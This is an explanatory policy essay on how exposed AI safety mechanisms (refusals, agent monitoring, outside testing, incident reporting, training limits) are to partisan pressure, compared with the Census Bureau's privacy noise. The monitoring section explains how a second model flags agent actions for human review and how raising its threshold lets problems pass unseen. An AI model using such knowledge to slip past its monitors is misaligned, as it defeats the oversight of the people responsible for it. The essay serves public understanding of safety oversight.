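Congress could also move the Census Bureau out of the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary could then no longer give it orders, but the president might still control it by replacing its director. The director has a fixed five-year term, but the president can end it early. In August 2025, Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who also had a fixed term, after a weak jobs report.

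A law forbidding such firings might not survive in court. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not shield the single director of an agency with significant executive power from removal. A court might treat a statistical agency differently because it has less power over the public than a financial regulator, but Congress could not count on that.

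The administration wants to concentrate control instead. According to Pierson and colleagues, it has proposed moving the Bureau of Labor Statistics into the Commerce Department. The order does not apply to the bureau now, but a commerce secretary could extend it to the bureau after the move.

### Is it undemocratic to protect a safeguard from elected officials?

All these remedies make it harder for a new government to change course. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the Boston session, made the case for political control: "Finding that optimal balance is inherently a policy decision." Voters can remove a president whose commerce secretary chooses badly, but not the career executives who chose epsilon. A rule that keeps elected officials out of the decision lets unelected experts make the final decision on how much accuracy a town must give up for its residents' privacy.

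The usual reply relies on the Data Foundation's distinction between policy, which accountable officials should set, and method, which statisticians should choose. On this view, a secretary could properly have ordered the Bureau to make its figures twice as accurate, or to publish exact totals for every town. The order instead banned a whole class of methods without setting any level of accuracy or risk.

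That reply does not work against someone who objects to any deliberate change to a published number, because banning noise is the policy that person wants.

A better reply is that the safeguard's legal protections are democratic too. Congress passed Title 13 and the Evidence Act, and the Trust Regulation implements the Evidence Act. An official who enforces these protections against an appointed secretary is upholding decisions that elected representatives made. It is hard to see why the secretary has a stronger democratic claim than those laws, which Congress can change if voters want something else.

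This argument supports delay and openness more than it supports a permanent veto for experts. Before banning a method, a secretary could be required to publish the evidence, estimate what each table would lose and how much risk would remain, and take public comments. Georgetown CCF notes that the 2026 order took effect without any opportunity for comment. The secretary could still ban the method afterwards, so elected officials would keep control. The case for making them wait is strongest when a mistake would expose people's answers, because electing a new government could not undo the exposure.

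## How exposed are AI safety mechanisms?

AI safety is politicized in the United States, but at the end of 2026 it is only partly polarized. Majorities in both parties want safeguards. The parties divide more over how fast AI should develop, how much China matters, and whether Donald Trump is handling the issue well. Most AI safety mechanisms are therefore less exposed to partisan attacks than the noise added to census data was, but companies can drop many of them without anyone noticing.

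### What voters in each party want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24 to 28. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. *Trump and AI*, a web survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked whether they prioritized safety or innovation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares confidence in federal regulation of AI in 2024 and February 2026.

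| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Safety comes before innovation | September 2026 | 80% | 73% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI | September 2026 | 4% | 40% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well | February 2026 | 74% | 61% |

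Sampling error could explain much of the small gap on safety and innovation. The parties switched positions on federal regulation after Trump succeeded Joe Biden, so probably many people were judging the president rather than regulation itself.

Agreement weakens when a question mentions China. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, found that only 13 percent of Trump's voters wanted the government to leave AI to the market. But Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, at 42 percent each, between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among his other voters, 54 percent chose safety even if China moved faster. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a later Politico poll, which found that 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they disagreed about whether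 the country should risk falling behind to prevent it.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42 to 40 percent, which is within the margin of error (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. People often take their views on technical questions from party leaders, so these opinions could change quickly if leaders chose clear sides. Opinion shows early signs of dividing by party. In May, Axios (2026) reported that 44 percent of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats.

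### Who is fighting whom?

The disputes within the parties are at least as sharp as those between them. Trump wants rapid development with few rules, and at the end of 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* concluded that this made Republicans "the AI party". But Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri have warned about AI's rapid growth, according to the Daily Herald. The White House told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed a safety bill by a fellow Republican, Doug Fiefia. Rothschild notes that Democrats talk about the urgency of the problem but have no common plan. Many in Congress rejected federal safeguards that were weaker than existing state laws and preferred to wait for the midterm elections.

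The AI industry's political money is divided more by company than by party. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, each have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

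Leading the Future and Public First had their largest fight in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters opposed it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, but Republicans were also behind on nearly every other issue, so the election is weak evidence about AI policy.

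In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White said that the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". If politicians come to see a safety rule as serving one company's commercial interests, they can oppose it without opposing safety in general.

### What Washington changed and the states passed

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department in 2023 to test advanced models and develop standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department later banned census noise, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center's new mission was to make voluntary testing agreements with companies, focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological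 weapons, and resist burdensome foreign rules.

The government dropped the word "safety" from CAISI's name but kept testing models. By June 2026, CAISI was central to a proposal for mandatory testing before release, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines. A mechanism that Democrats created survived a hostile administration, probably because officials could present it as national security.

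Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was similarly selective. It directed CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Republicans already associated those subjects with the left. The plan also called for more evaluation of AI's risks to national security.

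The administration and its allies have tried harder to override state laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's main budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against it because it would have affected her state's protections for musicians and children, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Senators were less united than that count implies, since even Cruz voted for removal once the plan had failed. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

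By the end of 2025, two states had passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. Both states have Democratic governors, while Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI "bill of rights" failed in Republican-led Florida. State law therefore makes support for AI safety look more Democratic than it is among the public.

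In Politico's poll, 59 percent of Trump's voters and 51 percent of Kamala Harris's wanted the federal government to set the rules. The dispute over a single national rule is mostly about whether Congress would replace the state laws with anything comparable. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit related to Public First, which opposes blocking state laws "without adequate federal safeguards".

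### The dispute over pacing

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On September 12 he called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most powerful models so that safeguards can catch up. Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Trump opposed a slowdown because China might take the lead. On September 29 the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

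*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a more detailed plan that Amodei set out on November 30. Congress would require risk assessments and independent audits, place evaluators inside the labs, and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or releases. The same day, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Brockman is also a major donor to the network that campaigns for light regulation, so campaign donations don't reliably show who supports pacing.

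David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Sacks argued that big labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance while companies with many small custom models cannot. Simple arithmetic supports part of his argument. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million in revenue spends all of it.

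But the charge depends on which companies the law covers. California imposes its strictest requirements only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs. Exempting everyone else would answer most of Sacks's objection, but it would also leave out some smaller models that people can download and strip of their guardrails.

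Amodei's company, Anthropic, might gain from the rules and still be right that the public needs them. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic had already delayed some releases and postponed the first stage of training its next model for six weeks. These delays are some evidence that the company is sincere, since they slowed its own work, but they also give it a commercial reason to want its rivals to accept the same delays.

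The dispute resembles the early stage of a partisan one. The president and a prominent adviser oppose pacing, but its best-known supporters are company executives rather than Democratic leaders. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers increasingly regard those executives as a political liability, so the executives are unlikely to win Republicans over. An international agreement, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports, would probably divide voters more than domestic rules would. In a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

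### Five mechanisms

The exposure ratings below are judgments rather than measurements. They estimate how easily a mechanism could become a partisan target under current conditions.

| Mechanism | Who bears the cost | Visibility | Associated with | Who can end it | Likely substitute | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of help with weapons | Researchers with honest questions | High for people refused | No party | The developer, or a large buyer through a contract | Checks on users, screening of DNA orders | Low |
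| Monitoring of AI agents | The developer, and customers who lose privacy | Very low | Nobody in particular | The developer | Tighter limits on what agents can do | Low |
| Outside testing before release | The developer, through delay | Medium | Anthropic, and Biden's institute | The commerce secretary, or any developer while testing is voluntary | Private evaluators | Medium |
| Incident reporting | The developer | Low until something goes wrong | Democratic-led states | State legislatures, Congress | A federal reporting rule | Medium |
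| Limits on training | Developers and investors, and perhaps the US lead over China | High | Anthropic and OpenAI | Any company that breaks ranks | Testing and stronger security | High |

**Refusals.** Politicians would gain little by opposing refusals to help with nerve gas. Neither the "woke AI" order nor the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about such help. The greater danger is a broad rule written for another purpose. The government's draft purchasing clause, for example, made no exception for weapons, although nobody had campaigned for models that explain how to make them. Developers could replace some refusals with identity checks, and DNA manufacturers could screen orders for dangerous sequences, but neither would stop a model from explaining a method that needs only ordinary materials.

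**Monitoring.** AI agents can carry out long tasks on their own, such as editing code or running commands. Developers typically monitor an agent with a second model, which reads its actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to a person. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor flags 0.1 percent of them. At five minutes each, those 1,000 cases take 83 hours to review, or about ten full-time workers. If the company raises the threshold so that the monitor flags only 0.02 percent, it needs only two. This saves most of the cost of review, but the monitor misses more problems, and outsiders can't tell.

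Monitoring is more likely to be cut to save money than because of a political campaign. That could change if customers learned that monitors were reading their confidential work. Apple dropped its plan to check photos on people's phones after similar privacy complaints. A developer could instead restrict what its agents can access, but this would make them less useful and give the developer a commercial reason to loosen the restrictions later.

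**Outside testing.** The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose five labs each release four major models a year, and testing one takes a team six weeks. Testing all 20 would take 120 weeks of work, so CAISI would need three teams. With only one, it could finish eight tests a year, and developers could release the other 12 models before CAISI finished testing them. An administration could therefore disable the requirement by cutting staff, without repealing it. Private evaluators could fill part of the gap, but they may hesitate to report problems if developers choose and pay them.

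The testing program has survived one change of president, but mandatory testing would be more exposed than voluntary testing because it could delay a product and because Amodei is its best-known advocate. Opponents could attack the delay or Amodei's company, Anthropic, without questioning whether anyone should test the model.

**Incident reporting.** California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and sooner if lives are in immediate danger. Reporting burdens developers much less than delaying a product, and no group of voters loses by it. The main threat is a federal law that overrides the states, which The Next Web (2026) describes as the central demand of the industry's super PACs. A good federal reporting rule could improve on two state systems, but a law that merely canceled them would leave nothing in their place. Honesty can also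 backfire, as it did when the Census Bureau was open about epsilon. A developer that looks hard for incidents and reports them all may appear more dangerous than one that barely looks.

**Limits on training.** No general federal limit exists yet, so limiting the pace of training depends on companies keeping their word. If each of five labs had a 90 percent chance of keeping to an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all five would keep to it would be about 59 percent. In practice, one lab's departure would make the others more likely to leave. A law could keep them all in the agreement, as Amodei argues, but it would also turn a private choice into a visible government restriction.

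Even a modest limit would visibly slow a lab's work. If a lab completes a new model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it from using that model in its own development work for a third to a half of the cycle, though engineers could continue with the previous one. Opponents can easily describe the delay as an advantage for China, while supporters can't point to a particular disaster that it prevented. Testing and better security could reduce some risks without a limit, but they would not give safety researchers the extra time that the limit is meant to provide.

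### Does the census comparison hold?

There are good reasons to doubt that AI safety mechanisms are as exposed as the Census Bureau's privacy noise. The bureau is part of the department that banned the noise, but no cabinet secretary has the same authority over a private company's filters or monitors, and a company that refuses to remove them can go to court. Several developers also run separate safeguards, so the loss of one wouldn't end them all.

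An AI failure could also have visible victims, while exposure through census tables had no documented ones. If an official forced a developer to remove a refusal from its model, and the model then helped someone carry out an attack, voters could blame the official. Politicians may be reluctant to take that risk, especially when most of their own voters want AI kept under control.

These differences offer less protection than they seem to. Before a disaster, a refusal has the same political weakness as noise, because its drawbacks are visible and the harm it prevents is not. After a disaster, people might demand stronger safeguards or decide that the existing ones never worked. Broad support for a goal also doesn't protect a particular method of achieving it, as the noise ban shows.

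AI developers are easier to pressure because there are few of them. An official who wants to change the leading American models needs to influence only about five companies, all of which may want government contracts. Having several suppliers helps the government, because if one refuses its terms, as Anthropic did, the government can turn to another. It may also help attackers, who can use whichever supplier's model has the weakest safeguards.

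Private control also means that the law often doesn't require the protection a safeguard provides. After the noise ban, Title 13 still required the Census Bureau to protect people's answers. If a company stops monitoring its agents, most states have no law requiring it to provide the same protection another way. California comes closer, because it can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety plan. But the developer writes that plan and may weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.
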